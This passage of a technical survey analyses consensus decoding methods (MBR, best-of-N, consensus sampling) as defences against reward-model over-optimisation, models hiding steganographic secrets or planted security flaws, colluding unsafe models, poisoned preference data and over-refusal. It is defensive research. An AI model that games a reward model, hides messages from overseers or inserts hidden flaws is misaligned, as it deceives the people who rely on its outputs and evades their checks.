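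Real reward models produce a similar curve. Jinnai and colleagues trained small ones on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and used them as the proxy reward, which chooses the response in best-of-N. A larger reward model, trained on 9,600 comparisons, served as the gold reward, the stand-in for true quality. The gold score rose with N and then fell, and with limited training data the decline began once N passed 32. Jinnai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which the decline began after 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were noisy.

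Accuracy can fall steeply when a reward model chooses among many samples. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used OASST, an open reward model, to choose among them. On the maths problems of GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% by 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

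Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain both halves of the curve with a bound on regret, here the gap in true reward between best-of-N and a better comparison policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples, and let $C$ measure how rare the better policy's responses are under the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

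$$\text{Regret} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because best-of-N can make a response up to $N$ times as probable as in a single draw. A mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on ordinary samples can therefore become $N\varepsilon^2$ on the selected ones. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow at this rate. The best N under the bound is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so with a tenth of the reward model error, the best N is four to five times as large.

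One remedy is to stop increasing the number of samples, N, when true reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. Their HedgeTune algorithm uses this result to find the turning point. It needs true-reward scores for some examples, perhaps from a judge that would be too expensive to run on every request. Stopping early also misses good responses that more sampling would have produced.

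Preference training has the same weakness. The ideal RLHF solution scales a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the exact loss of true reward from such errors and show that it depends on this factor. Developers who weaken the KL penalty (lower $\beta$) to gain more reward therefore also magnify the reward model's mistakes.

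### The MBR-BoN rule

Jinnai and colleagues keep the large sample and change the score. Their method, MBR-BoN, adds the MBR score to the reward:

$$y_{\mathrm{MBR\text{-}BoN}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \left[ R(x, y) + \beta\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in Y} U(y, y') \right]$$

When $\beta$ is zero, this is best-of-N. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, differences in reward stop mattering and the rule becomes MBR decoding. For values in between, a response whose average similarity is 0.1 lower than another's needs $0.1\beta$ more reward to be chosen over it. Average utility measures closeness to the model's own samples, as the Wasserstein result showed, so the added term serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF.

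Suppose a user asks whether raw kidney beans, which are toxic until boiled, can go in a salad. The model gives three warnings and one recipe. To use invented numbers, the pairwise similarities among the warnings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the recipe has a similarity of 0.2 to each warning.

| Response | Reward | Average similarity | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 2 | Score at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
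| No. Raw kidney beans contain a toxin that boiling destroys. | 2.0 | 0.700 | 2.00 | **3.40** | 16.0 |
| No, boil them first, because they are toxic raw. | 1.8 | 0.725 | 1.80 | 3.25 | **16.3** |
| No. Soak them overnight and then boil them. | 1.5 | 0.675 | 1.50 | 2.85 | 15.0 |
| A long, neatly formatted recipe that uses them raw | 2.3 | 0.400 | **2.30** | 3.10 | 10.3 |

Best-of-N returns the dangerous recipe, which the reward model scores too highly because it is polished. With $\beta$ between 1 and 8, the rule returns the first warning, which has a slightly lower reward than the recipe but much more support. With $\beta$ above 8, it returns the medoid, even though the medoid has a lower reward than the first warning.

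The penalty helps here because the outlier is bad. As in the sky example, the penalty would be the same if the outlier were the only correct answer. MBR-BoN therefore improves on best-of-N only when high-scoring outliers are more often reward model errors than rare good answers.

Ichihara and colleagues describe more precisely which mistakes such a penalty guards against. They analysed a randomised version of the rule, which chooses a probability for each response instead of a single winner. They proved that this version is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible reward error, assuming that similar responses have similar errors. Under that assumption, the reward model may heavily overrate an outlier relative to the other samples, but it can overrate a central response only slightly. The penalty therefore gives little protection when the reward model overrates the whole central group.

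### Why a KL penalty works badly with few samples

Jinnai and colleagues also tried subtracting the KL divergence, as RLHF does. For a system that always returns $y$, the divergence reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_y \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This penalty depends only on the probability of one exact wording. It treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated, while an embedding places them close together. With a large enough $\beta$, the rule returns the most probable sample, which may rank highest only because it is short.

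The penalty also varies widely in size. For one question about Broadway actors, the divergences for 128 responses ranged from 627 to 5,870. Jinnai and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of samples needed for a trustworthy lower bound on a KL divergence grows exponentially with the divergence, so 128 responses are too few for reliable estimates.

In their experiments, the KL version improved only slightly on best-of-N. It did worse in Ichihara and colleagues' tests. On AlpacaFarm, with the SHP-Large reward model, its choices beat best-of-N's only 26% of the time, even with the penalty tuned to its weakest available setting.

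### MBR-BoN on harmlessness prompts

Jinnai and colleagues tested MBR-BoN on Mistral 7B and on Dolly, a smaller open model. They sampled up to 128 responses per prompt, using 805 AlpacaFarm instructions and 1,000 prompts each from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf. They used three open reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST, as proxies and a more accurate one, Eurus, as the gold reward. The utility function was the cosine similarity of embeddings. In most settings, MBR-BoN scored higher on Eurus than best-of-N or MBR decoding alone.

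Ichihara and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral, the same datasets and five proxies. They counted how often each method's response beat the best-of-N response on Eurus's score, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% means no difference. The table shows their harmlessness results. Its second column gives the rank correlation between each proxy and Eurus, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

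| Proxy reward model | Correlation with Eurus | Random sample beats best-of-N (%) | MBR alone beats best-of-N (%) | MBR-BoN beats best-of-N (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 52.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 49.9 |

MBR decoding chooses by agreement alone, without the reward model, so its choices are the same in every row and only the opponent changes. By Eurus's scoring, MBR wins 57.4% of the time against best-of-N with SHP-Large, a very weak opponent that loses even to a random sample more often than not. Against best-of-N with RM-Mistral-7B, a good reward model, MBR wins only 14.8% of the time.

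MBR also won more often than a random sample in every row, which suggests the most typical response to these prompts was somewhat better than an average one. With SHP-Large, the combination beat best-of-N more often than MBR alone did. Therefore, even a reward model with a correlation of 0.09 provided some useful information once agreement had removed its worst choices.

MBR-BoN's gain was large where the reward model was poor, so the large gains on harmlessness do not show that agreement is especially good at safety. With SHP-Large, MBR-BoN's win rate was 62.2% on harmlessness but only 50.2% on AlpacaFarm and 52.4% on helpfulness. SHP-Large's correlation with Eurus was also much higher on AlpacaFarm (0.29) and helpfulness (0.38) than on harmlessness. OASST was about equally accurate on all three sets, and MBR-BoN's win rate with it was between 50.6% and 52.5% on each.

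The values of $\beta$ that Jinnai and colleagues selected fit the same explanation.

| Proxy reward model | Helpfulness | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |
| SHP-XL | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| OASST | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Because $\beta$ converts similarity into reward points, it depends on each reward model's scale, and only values in the same row are comparable. For the two SHP models, the best weight on agreement was 20 to 40 times as high for harmlessness as for helpfulness. The OASST row is less informative because 20 was the highest value tried, and the best value may be higher.

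The advantage of MBR-BoN disappears when the proxy is close to the gold reward. Jinnai and colleagues used each reward model as the gold reward for outputs selected with another. SHP-Large and SHP-XL have a correlation of 0.66. When one was the proxy and the other the gold reward, the best $\beta$ was near zero and MBR-BoN had little or no advantage. The same happened with a small reward model they trained on 4,000 clean comparisons. In the harmlessness table, the gain disappears by a correlation of 0.60.

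Some of the gain may come from favouring longer responses rather than from agreement. Ichihara and colleagues tried a rule that ignores similarity and penalises short answers by subtracting $\beta$ divided by the response's length from the reward. With OASST as the reward model, this rule beat best-of-N 52.2% of the time on harmlessness, against 52.1% for MBR-BoN. It did slightly better than MBR-BoN with RM-Mistral-7B, but clearly worse with SHP-Large, at 54.8% against 62.2%. Agreement therefore seems to add little beyond the effect of length unless the reward model is very weak.

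All of these scores are automatic. Jinnai and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be desirable, and a win on Eurus's score could reflect a less dangerous answer or a better-written one. MBR-BoN also needs some trusted judgements, because they chose $\beta$ using Eurus scores on 1,000 development prompts, though as few as 10 were enough to beat best-of-N. The method added little computation. On their hardware, generating 128 responses took 134 seconds and comparing them took 2 seconds.

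### Training a model on the selected responses

MBR-BoN can also produce data for preference training. Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each training instruction and built one preference pair from them for DPO, with MBR-BoN's choice as the winner and the response with the lowest OASST reward as the loser. A second set of pairs used best-of-N's choice as the winner. The researchers trained Mistral on about 9,700 instructions from AlpacaFarm and 5,000 each from the helpfulness and harmlessness sets.

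The models trained on MBR-BoN's choices scored higher on Eurus than those trained on best-of-N's, and both did much better than models trained on pairs from only two random samples. GPT-4o's grades of 300 responses per dataset gave the same overall result. Jinnai and colleagues suggest that the selected responses were better and also closer to what the model would normally write, which earlier research had found to help preference training. Agreement improved the training data in this experiment, but the reward model's scores still determined which response was labeled worst and influenced which was labeled best.

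### Other ways to penalise unusual responses

MBR-BoN is one of several methods that distrust high scores on unusual responses. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than the KL divergence when a policy concentrates on rare responses. The difference shows in the weights. KL regularisation multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of its reward, while the chi-squared version multiplies it by

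$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x, y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a response 10 points above the threshold gets 10 times the weight of one that is 1 point above it. Under the exponential rule it would get about 8,100 times the weight. Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed $\beta$ their guarantee does not weaken as N grows. With OASST on GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy eventually fell, while their method's did not.

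Yu and colleagues consider that method too conservative because it treats all departures from the model's usual behaviour alike. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward. The error reflects how typical a response is of the model's answers in general, whereas MBR compares the response with other answers to the same prompt. They trained the network only on GSM8K and measured accuracy at 512 samples.

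| Basis for choosing | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Typicality alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On two of the three sets, typicality alone did better than typicality combined with the reward model. A bad enough reward model can therefore be worth ignoring, which supports using consensus as a fallback when no trustworthy reward exists. But these tasks all have definite answers, so unusual responses are often wrong. Yu and colleagues did not test harmlessness.

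### Disagreement among the people who judge

A single reward score also hides disagreement among people. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, start from several ratings of each response, $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and choose the response with the highest value of

$$V(y) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma R_i(y)} \right)$$

A low rating makes its exponential term large, so it lowers $V$ more than a high rating raises it. Suppose one response gets ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another gets 4, 4, 4 and 3. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3.75, but with $\gamma = 1$ its $V$ is 2.33 and the second's is 3.64, so the method returns the second. A developer can also limit how far $V$ may fall below the average.

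DARC could suit harmlessness, because a response that most people like and a few find dangerous may be one to avoid. Several human ratings of each new response are rarely available, so Zou and colleagues perturb a reward model and use the variation in its scores as a substitute. They report less disagreement and fewer very poor outcomes at a competitive average quality. They acknowledge that their guarantees apply to real human ratings and not directly to the substitute.

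### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also look for agreement among reward models. If each model's score is the true reward plus its own error, averaging many scores cancels the errors. According to Paes and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Paes and colleagues also prove that the result of aligning to the average reward of $n$ models approaches the result of aligning to the average of all the models one could have trained, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

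That limit is the ideal only if the errors average to zero. If every reward model overrates confident answers, so does their average, and adding models to the ensemble only makes its error more consistent. Paes and colleagues use this to explain the "herding" that Eisenstein and colleagues observed in *Helping or Herding?*, where ensembles removed independent errors but kept the shared ones. Shared errors are likely because developers often fine-tune all the members of an ensemble from one base model.

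Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much the overlap costs. If $J$ judges have errors of equal size and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the panel reduces error only as much as a smaller number of independent judges would:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J - 1)\rho}$$

In a test with judges from three model families, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. In the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab report that Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles help more when their members already differ before reward-model training.

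Panels still helped a little. Afrin and Shihab took 32 answers to each GSM8K problem from a very small model and had five judges choose among them. Averaging the judges' scores picked a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, though about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. When panel sizes were compared, five judges did 2.8 percentage points better than one on average and overstated the quality of the chosen answer less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

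Disagreement between judges cannot reveal errors they all share. Suppose four judges each give a response 8 out of 10. The response may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all four may overrate it by 5. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

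For maths, such a program is easy to write. For open-ended responses, the usual substitute is another judge from outside the panel, but Afrin and Shihab found that this can be unreliable too. They compared two such judges from different model families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

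## Agreement between separate models, with the option to abstain

Samples from one model share that model's faults, so checking whether they agree can't expose a fault that most of them contain. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) argues that agreement between separately built models is more useful. Its algorithm, consensus sampling, returns a response only if several models could plausibly have written it. If it finds no such response, it abstains, meaning it returns no answer.

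Kalai and colleagues are concerned with harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output. A program might do its job and also contain a deliberate security hole, or a picture of a cat might carry a secret message (steganography). They cite proofs that no inspector, however intelligent, can reliably detect or remove some harms of this kind. Preference training is weak against such harms because an annotator who compares two programs has no reason to prefer the clean one if the flaw in the other is invisible.

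Probabilities can provide evidence that the output itself doesn't. A language model can compute the probability of any response, including one that another model wrote. If a trustworthy model would have written a program about as often as a suspect one, returning that program is about as safe as using the trustworthy model. If only the suspect model was likely to write it, the reason may be something hidden in the program. People can't calculate such probabilities for themselves. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, notes that nobody can look at a picture of a cat and give the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat.

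### How consensus sampling works

The developer supplies $k$ models, the number $s$ of them assumed to be safe, and a limit of $R$ rounds. The algorithm doesn't need to know which models are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose one of the $k$ models at random and sample a response $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability of $y$ under every model, and sort these from the smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to the largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
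3. Return $y$ with probability $m(y)/\bar{p}(y)$, where
$$m(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y), \qquad \bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)$$
4. Otherwise discard $y$ and start the next round. After $R$ rounds with nothing returned, abstain.

The ratio in step 3 is the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all $k$. It is at most 1, which it reaches when all the models give $y$ the same probability. It is close to 0 when a few models give $y$ a high probability and the rest give it almost none.

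Suppose two safe models and one unsafe model have three possible outputs, of which A and B are safe and U is unsafe. The unsafe model produces U 90% of the time.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of all three | Mean of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.317 | 0.2250 | 71% |
| **B** | 0.499 | 0.599 | 0.050 | 0.383 | 0.2745 | 72% |
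| **U** | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.301 | 0.0010 | 0.3% |

A system that picked a model at random and returned whatever it wrote would be unsafe 30% of the time. Consensus sampling draws the unsafe response U just as often but accepts it about once in every 300 times it is drawn. With five rounds, it returns A 43.6% of the time, B 53.1% and U 0.19%, and it abstains 3.1% of the time.

### The bound on risk

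Let $q(U)$ be the probability that consensus sampling returns an unsafe output. Kalai and colleagues prove that for every group $S$ of $s$ models

$$q(U) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(U)$$

The bound is tightest when $S$ contains the $s$ safest models, so the risk is at most $R$ times their average risk.

The proof starts with a single round. Step 1 draws $y$ with probability $\bar{p}(y)$, and step 3 accepts it with probability $m(y)/\bar{p}(y)$. The round therefore returns $y$ with probability

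$$\bar{p}(y) \cdot \frac{m(y)}{\bar{p}(y)} = m(y)$$

There are at most $R$ rounds, so the probability of returning $y$ is at most $R\,m(y)$. Since $m(y)$ is the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities, it can't exceed the mean over any group of $s$ models. Replacing it with the mean over $S$ and summing over the unsafe outputs gives the bound.

This argument holds whichever outputs are unsafe, so nobody has to define or recognise them. It also holds whatever the other $k-s$ models do, even if they are designed to defeat the algorithm. In the example, the two safe models have a risk of 0.1%, so the bound is 0.5%. The true figure is 0.19%.

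Adding rounds can reduce abstention with little added risk. Each round returns a response with probability $Z$, the sum of $m(y)$ over all outputs, so the algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. The unsafe share of the responses it returns is the same for any $R$. In the example, $Z$ is about 0.5, and going from five rounds to ten cuts abstention from 3.1% to 0.1% while raising the risk only from 0.19% to 0.20%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can abstain less without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

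### How overlap governs abstention

A system that always abstains is perfectly safe and useless. How often consensus sampling answers depends on the overlap between the safe models:

$$\Delta = \sum_{y} \min_{i \in S} p_i(y)$$

Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never produce the same response have an overlap of 0. When the safe models are a majority, the probability of abstaining is at most $(1 - \Delta/s)^R$.

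The reason is easiest to see with two safe models out of three. The unsafe model can give a response a probability of zero, but that is only one of the two smallest probabilities. The other is at least as large as the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, so $m(y)$ is at least half of that smaller safe probability, and $Z$ is at least $\Delta/2$. In the worked example, the overlap is 0.9 and the limit on abstention is 5%. With an overlap of 0.2, bringing the limit below 5% would take 29 rounds, and the bound on risk would then be 29 times the safe models' average.

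Long responses make overlap very small, even when both models are harmless. Suppose two safe models differ in one punctuation habit, which one model follows 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap is about 4% over 100 independent choices and about 0.005% over 400. At 0.005%, bringing abstention below 5% could take more than 100,000 rounds. Real models may overlap more, because a good model tends to continue whatever convention a text has already adopted, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

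They nevertheless call low overlap a crucial limitation, citing experiments on the copyright method that inspired theirs. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split a training set so that each protected work appeared in only one half, and trained a model on each half. For any given work, the model that never saw it is the safe one. They then sampled in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which makes a text that only one model has memorised very unlikely to appear. With language models of 350 million parameters, the method worked well for single tokens and slightly improved predictions. But the guarantee weakens with every token. If the average they measured held throughout a 100-token response, the bound on the probability of copying a text would be at least 7 million times the probability the safe model gives it.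 Whether that is acceptable depends on how small the safe model's probability was.

Overlap is natural for short responses, such as yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers like chemical formulas. For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small trusted model write every response, with different large models supplying only short hints. A later copyright paper, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), combines two models token by token and gives less weight to whichever has dominated the text so far. These methods make overlap more likely but don't guarantee it for ordinary conversation.

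### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on strings of 64 random bits. One safe source generated 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the other generated 1s with a probability of 52%. The unsafe source embedded a secret of 1 to 16 bits at positions known only to someone with a key. Over 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more than short ones. A one-bit secret appears by chance in half of all strings, so finding one is not evidence of tampering, while a 16-bit secret appears by chance in about one in 65,000. The two safe sources overlapped by roughly 87%, far more than two language models are likely to overlap over a page of text.

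The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two sources produced ordinary images from 30 prompts, and a third hid a 20-digit card number in each of its images. The third source's 150 images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all of them. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts at any setting, and it abstained 37% of the time with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

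This result was almost certain in advance. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The unsafe source put all its probability on one image, which an ordinary source would almost never produce, so the algorithm had almost no chance of accepting it. The formula gives abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, close to the rates observed on 30 prompts. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It confirms that the arithmetic works on real image probabilities, but it doesn't test whether separately trained models overlap enough.

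### Planted faults and shared weaknesses

The bound is useful when the safe models' own risk is tiny. A clean model might insert one particular hidden flaw into a program once in a billion responses, and ten times that is still negligible. Kalai contrasts this with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. He suggests that these might succeed against today's models 5% of the time, and ten times that is 50%, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

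Agreement can even increase the danger when most models have the same weakness. If model 1 in the worked example also produces U 90% of the time, picking a model at random is unsafe 60% of the time. Consensus sampling, still assuming two safe models, returns U 80% of the time, because U is now the output with the most support. The theorem still holds, but its limit is five times the average risk of the two safest models. That average is now 45%, so the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out.

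Setting $s$ to 1 would help, since a response then needs support from all three models. The risk falls to 0.4%, but the system abstains 59% of the time. A single hostile model could also make it abstain every time by giving zero probability to anything the others write. Choosing $s$ therefore requires judging how many models have a given fault. Models from different developers are unlikely to contain the same planted flaw, but they may well share a weakness from similar training data, and their measured errors are considerably correlated.

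Consensus sampling also needs the probability of each complete response under every model, which many commercial services don't provide. The proof doesn't cover models whose reported probabilities are inaccurate.

Repeated use weakens the protection too. The unsafe models' influence is equivalent to choosing one of $R$ responses written by the safe models or abstaining. With these $R+1$ options, each response can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of a secret, or about 2.6 bits when $R$ is 5. The card number in the image experiment takes 67 bits, so leaking all of it would take at least 26 responses. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) finds a similar gap in the copyright guarantee, which covers a single prompt but not repeated prompting.

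### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Abstaining does little harm if someone else can take over. For instance, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* proposes that a system learning to imitate people should ask for help when plausible models disagree about probabilities. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider abstention unacceptable for ordinary work such as medical questions or programming, and their version, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always answers.

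It runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps the rejected responses. If every round fails, it enters the "trace phase" and shortlists the rejected responses that had the highest chance of acceptance, up to $s$ of them. For each one, it adds up the largest $n-s$ of the $n$ models' probabilities, and it returns the response with the highest total. This is meant to stop hostile models from blocking a good response by giving it a very low probability.

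The change adds a term to the bound. With $\mu(U)$ for the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ for the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe,

$$q(U) \le R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks towards zero as $R$ grows. This approximation requires substantial overlap and enough rounds. If $Z$ is 0.001, the term is still about 90% of $\rho(U)$ after 100 rounds. The proof also gives no useful bound on $\rho(U)$.

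The worked example shows how the trace phase can go wrong. The phase begins in the 3.1% of cases where the original algorithm would abstain. U is the most common rejected response, and model 3 gives it a probability of 0.9, more than any model gives A or B, so U wins if it reaches the shortlist. If repeated candidates are counted separately, this happens in about a third of those cases and raises the total risk from 0.19% to about 1.2%.

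Cui and colleagues tested both methods on simulated groups of models. They took the safe models' probabilities from Qwen models' responses to two sets of harmful requests, then altered those probabilities to represent unsafe models. Their "safe rate" is the share of runs that end with a response from a safe model, so an abstention counts as a failure. The results look different when abstentions are counted separately from unsafe answers.

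| Setting | Method | From a safe model (%) | From an unsafe model (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 82.9 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0 |

The reliable version delivers far more answers from safe models, and a larger share of its answers come from them. But it also doubles the share of runs that end with an answer from an unsafe model. That may be a good trade if a wrong answer is merely unhelpful, but it is a bad one for hidden security flaws, where a single unsafe output can do the damage and declining to answer does none. Plain consensus sampling abstained in 72% of the runs with an unsafe minority, so the extra term in the bound was substantial in this test.

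Cui and colleagues also add a feedback step that excludes a model from similar tasks after it supports a response later found to be unsafe. About 90% of the models this step flagged were unsafe. The step needs an outside method of judging responses, which the original algorithm was designed to do without.

### Comparing draws of a model's parameters

Uncertainty-aware MBR avoids the need for matching probabilities. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, start from the fact that limited training data leaves a model's parameters (its weights) uncertain, since many settings would fit the data about equally well. They draw several settings $\theta$ from an estimated distribution, sample a set of responses $H_\theta$ from each resulting model, and compare them all:

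$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y'} \sum_{\theta} \sum_{y \in H_\theta} U(y, y')$$

Here $U$ is again the MBR utility function, and the candidates $y'$ are all the sampled responses. A claim produced under only one setting of the parameters will get little support. The method compares finished texts, so it also works with services that hide their probabilities.

The gains were largest when the models differed most. For small translation models trained from scratch, combining four models drawn from one training run did about as well as using a single model with the same number of comparisons. Combining models from four separate runs raised the German-to-English score from 34.5 to 36.0 BLEU. On another German-to-English test, combining responses from three different language models raised the score from 24.6 to 29.1 BLEU. The 24.6 baseline is the average of the individual models' scores, so some of the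 gain may come from the stronger models, or from the extra samples and comparisons that the combination used.

The evidence on honesty is thinner. On news summaries, the method raised a fine-tuned Gemma-2B's score for factual consistency from 23.6 to between 26.1 and 32.9, depending on the variant. A single model trained with a standard optimiser scored 27.5, so several variants were no better than ordinary training. Daheim and colleagues did not test harmlessness.

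The method can also decline to answer. It ranks inputs by how well their responses agree and answers only those above a cut-off. In translation, quality rose as the system answered a smaller share of inputs. Agreement among responses from a single model was a usable signal with ordinary sampling, and agreement across several models was a better one. The single-model signal failed completely with beam search. Beam search looks for high-probability outputs and tends to return near-copies, so agreement is high whatever the quality.

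Similarity scores can't provide the guarantee that probabilities can. In the two versions of the sky example, the true explanation won with an average of 0.725 and the false one with 0.775, so a cut-off of 0.75 would have withheld the true answer and returned the false one. A program with a planted flaw may also differ from a clean one by a single line, which would barely affect most similarity scores.

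### Where the safe models come from

Voting among separately trained models can protect preference training against poisoned data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided hh-rlhf into 20 parts, trained a model on each part with DPO, and had the 20 models vote on every token. Changing one training example can affect only one model, and therefore only one vote. If the leading token has 14 votes and the next has 5, changing four examples cannot change which token wins.

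Ghitu and Wicker then planted a fault by altering 10% of the preference data. In all 24 comparisons, the fault appeared less often with voting than with a single model trained on the full dataset. For instance, its rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7% in one comparison and from 40.5% to 2.9% in another. Each voter had seen only a twentieth of the data, so some of the reduction may come from weaker training. The formal guarantee is much narrower. Even against one altered example, it covered only about the first six tokens of a response on average, and they note that it doesn't address attacks through prompts.

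Every voter in that experiment had been through preference training, and agreement protected what they had learned from it. Consensus sampling likewise depends on models that are already safe. Its theorem doesn't show how to obtain them, and Kalai says, "how you get those good models, I don't have an answer". The paper states that the method must be combined with other safety training and can't replace it.

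The safe models could in principle be made without preference training. For copied text, Vyas and colleagues get a safe model by leaving the protected work out of its training data, which requires no judgements about which responses are better. The same approach could work for a flaw planted in one dataset. It is much harder to use for dangerous requests, because the knowledge needed to answer them is spread across ordinary text and a model also has to learn when to withhold it. For these requests, consensus sampling needs several models that some other method has already made safe.

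## Harmlessness: whether the safe response is the common one

Consensus decoding makes a model more harmless only if safe responses outweigh harmful ones among its samples. Voting depends on how many responses refuse a dangerous request, while MBR decoding also depends on how similar the responses are, so the two can return opposite answers from the same samples.

### How four refusals can beat six compliant responses

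Suppose a model gives ten responses to a dangerous request. Four are refusals in almost the same words, with a similarity of 0.95 to one another. The other six comply, each in its own way, and have a similarity of only 0.5 to one another. Every refusal has a similarity of 0.2 to every compliant response. Leaving out each response's comparison with itself, the average similarities are

$$\text{refusal: } \frac{3(0.95) + 6(0.2)}{9} = 0.45, \qquad \text{compliant: } \frac{5(0.5) + 4(0.2)}{9} \approx 0.37$$

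A vote on whether to refuse or comply goes six to four for compliance. MBR decoding returns the medoid, which here is a refusal.

MBR decoding selects the refusal only because the compliant responses differ so much from one another. If their similarity rises above 0.65, their average passes 0.45 and MBR decoding returns a harmful response. This could easily happen when a dangerous question has one standard answer. Responses to the same prompt also share a topic, which tends to bring their embeddings closer.

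Refusals that restate the request are probably more similar to the compliant responses, which helps the refusals win. If the similarity between the two groups is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the compliant responses need a similarity of 0.73 to one another to win. More varied refusals do worse and, with the other numbers unchanged, lose once their similarity to one another drops below 0.7.

MBR decoding can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing a harmless request that superficially resembles a malicious one, and gives the example of a question about how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. If a model gives six varied, helpful answers to that question and four stock refusals, MBR decoding returns a refusal because the refusals are more alike than the answers.

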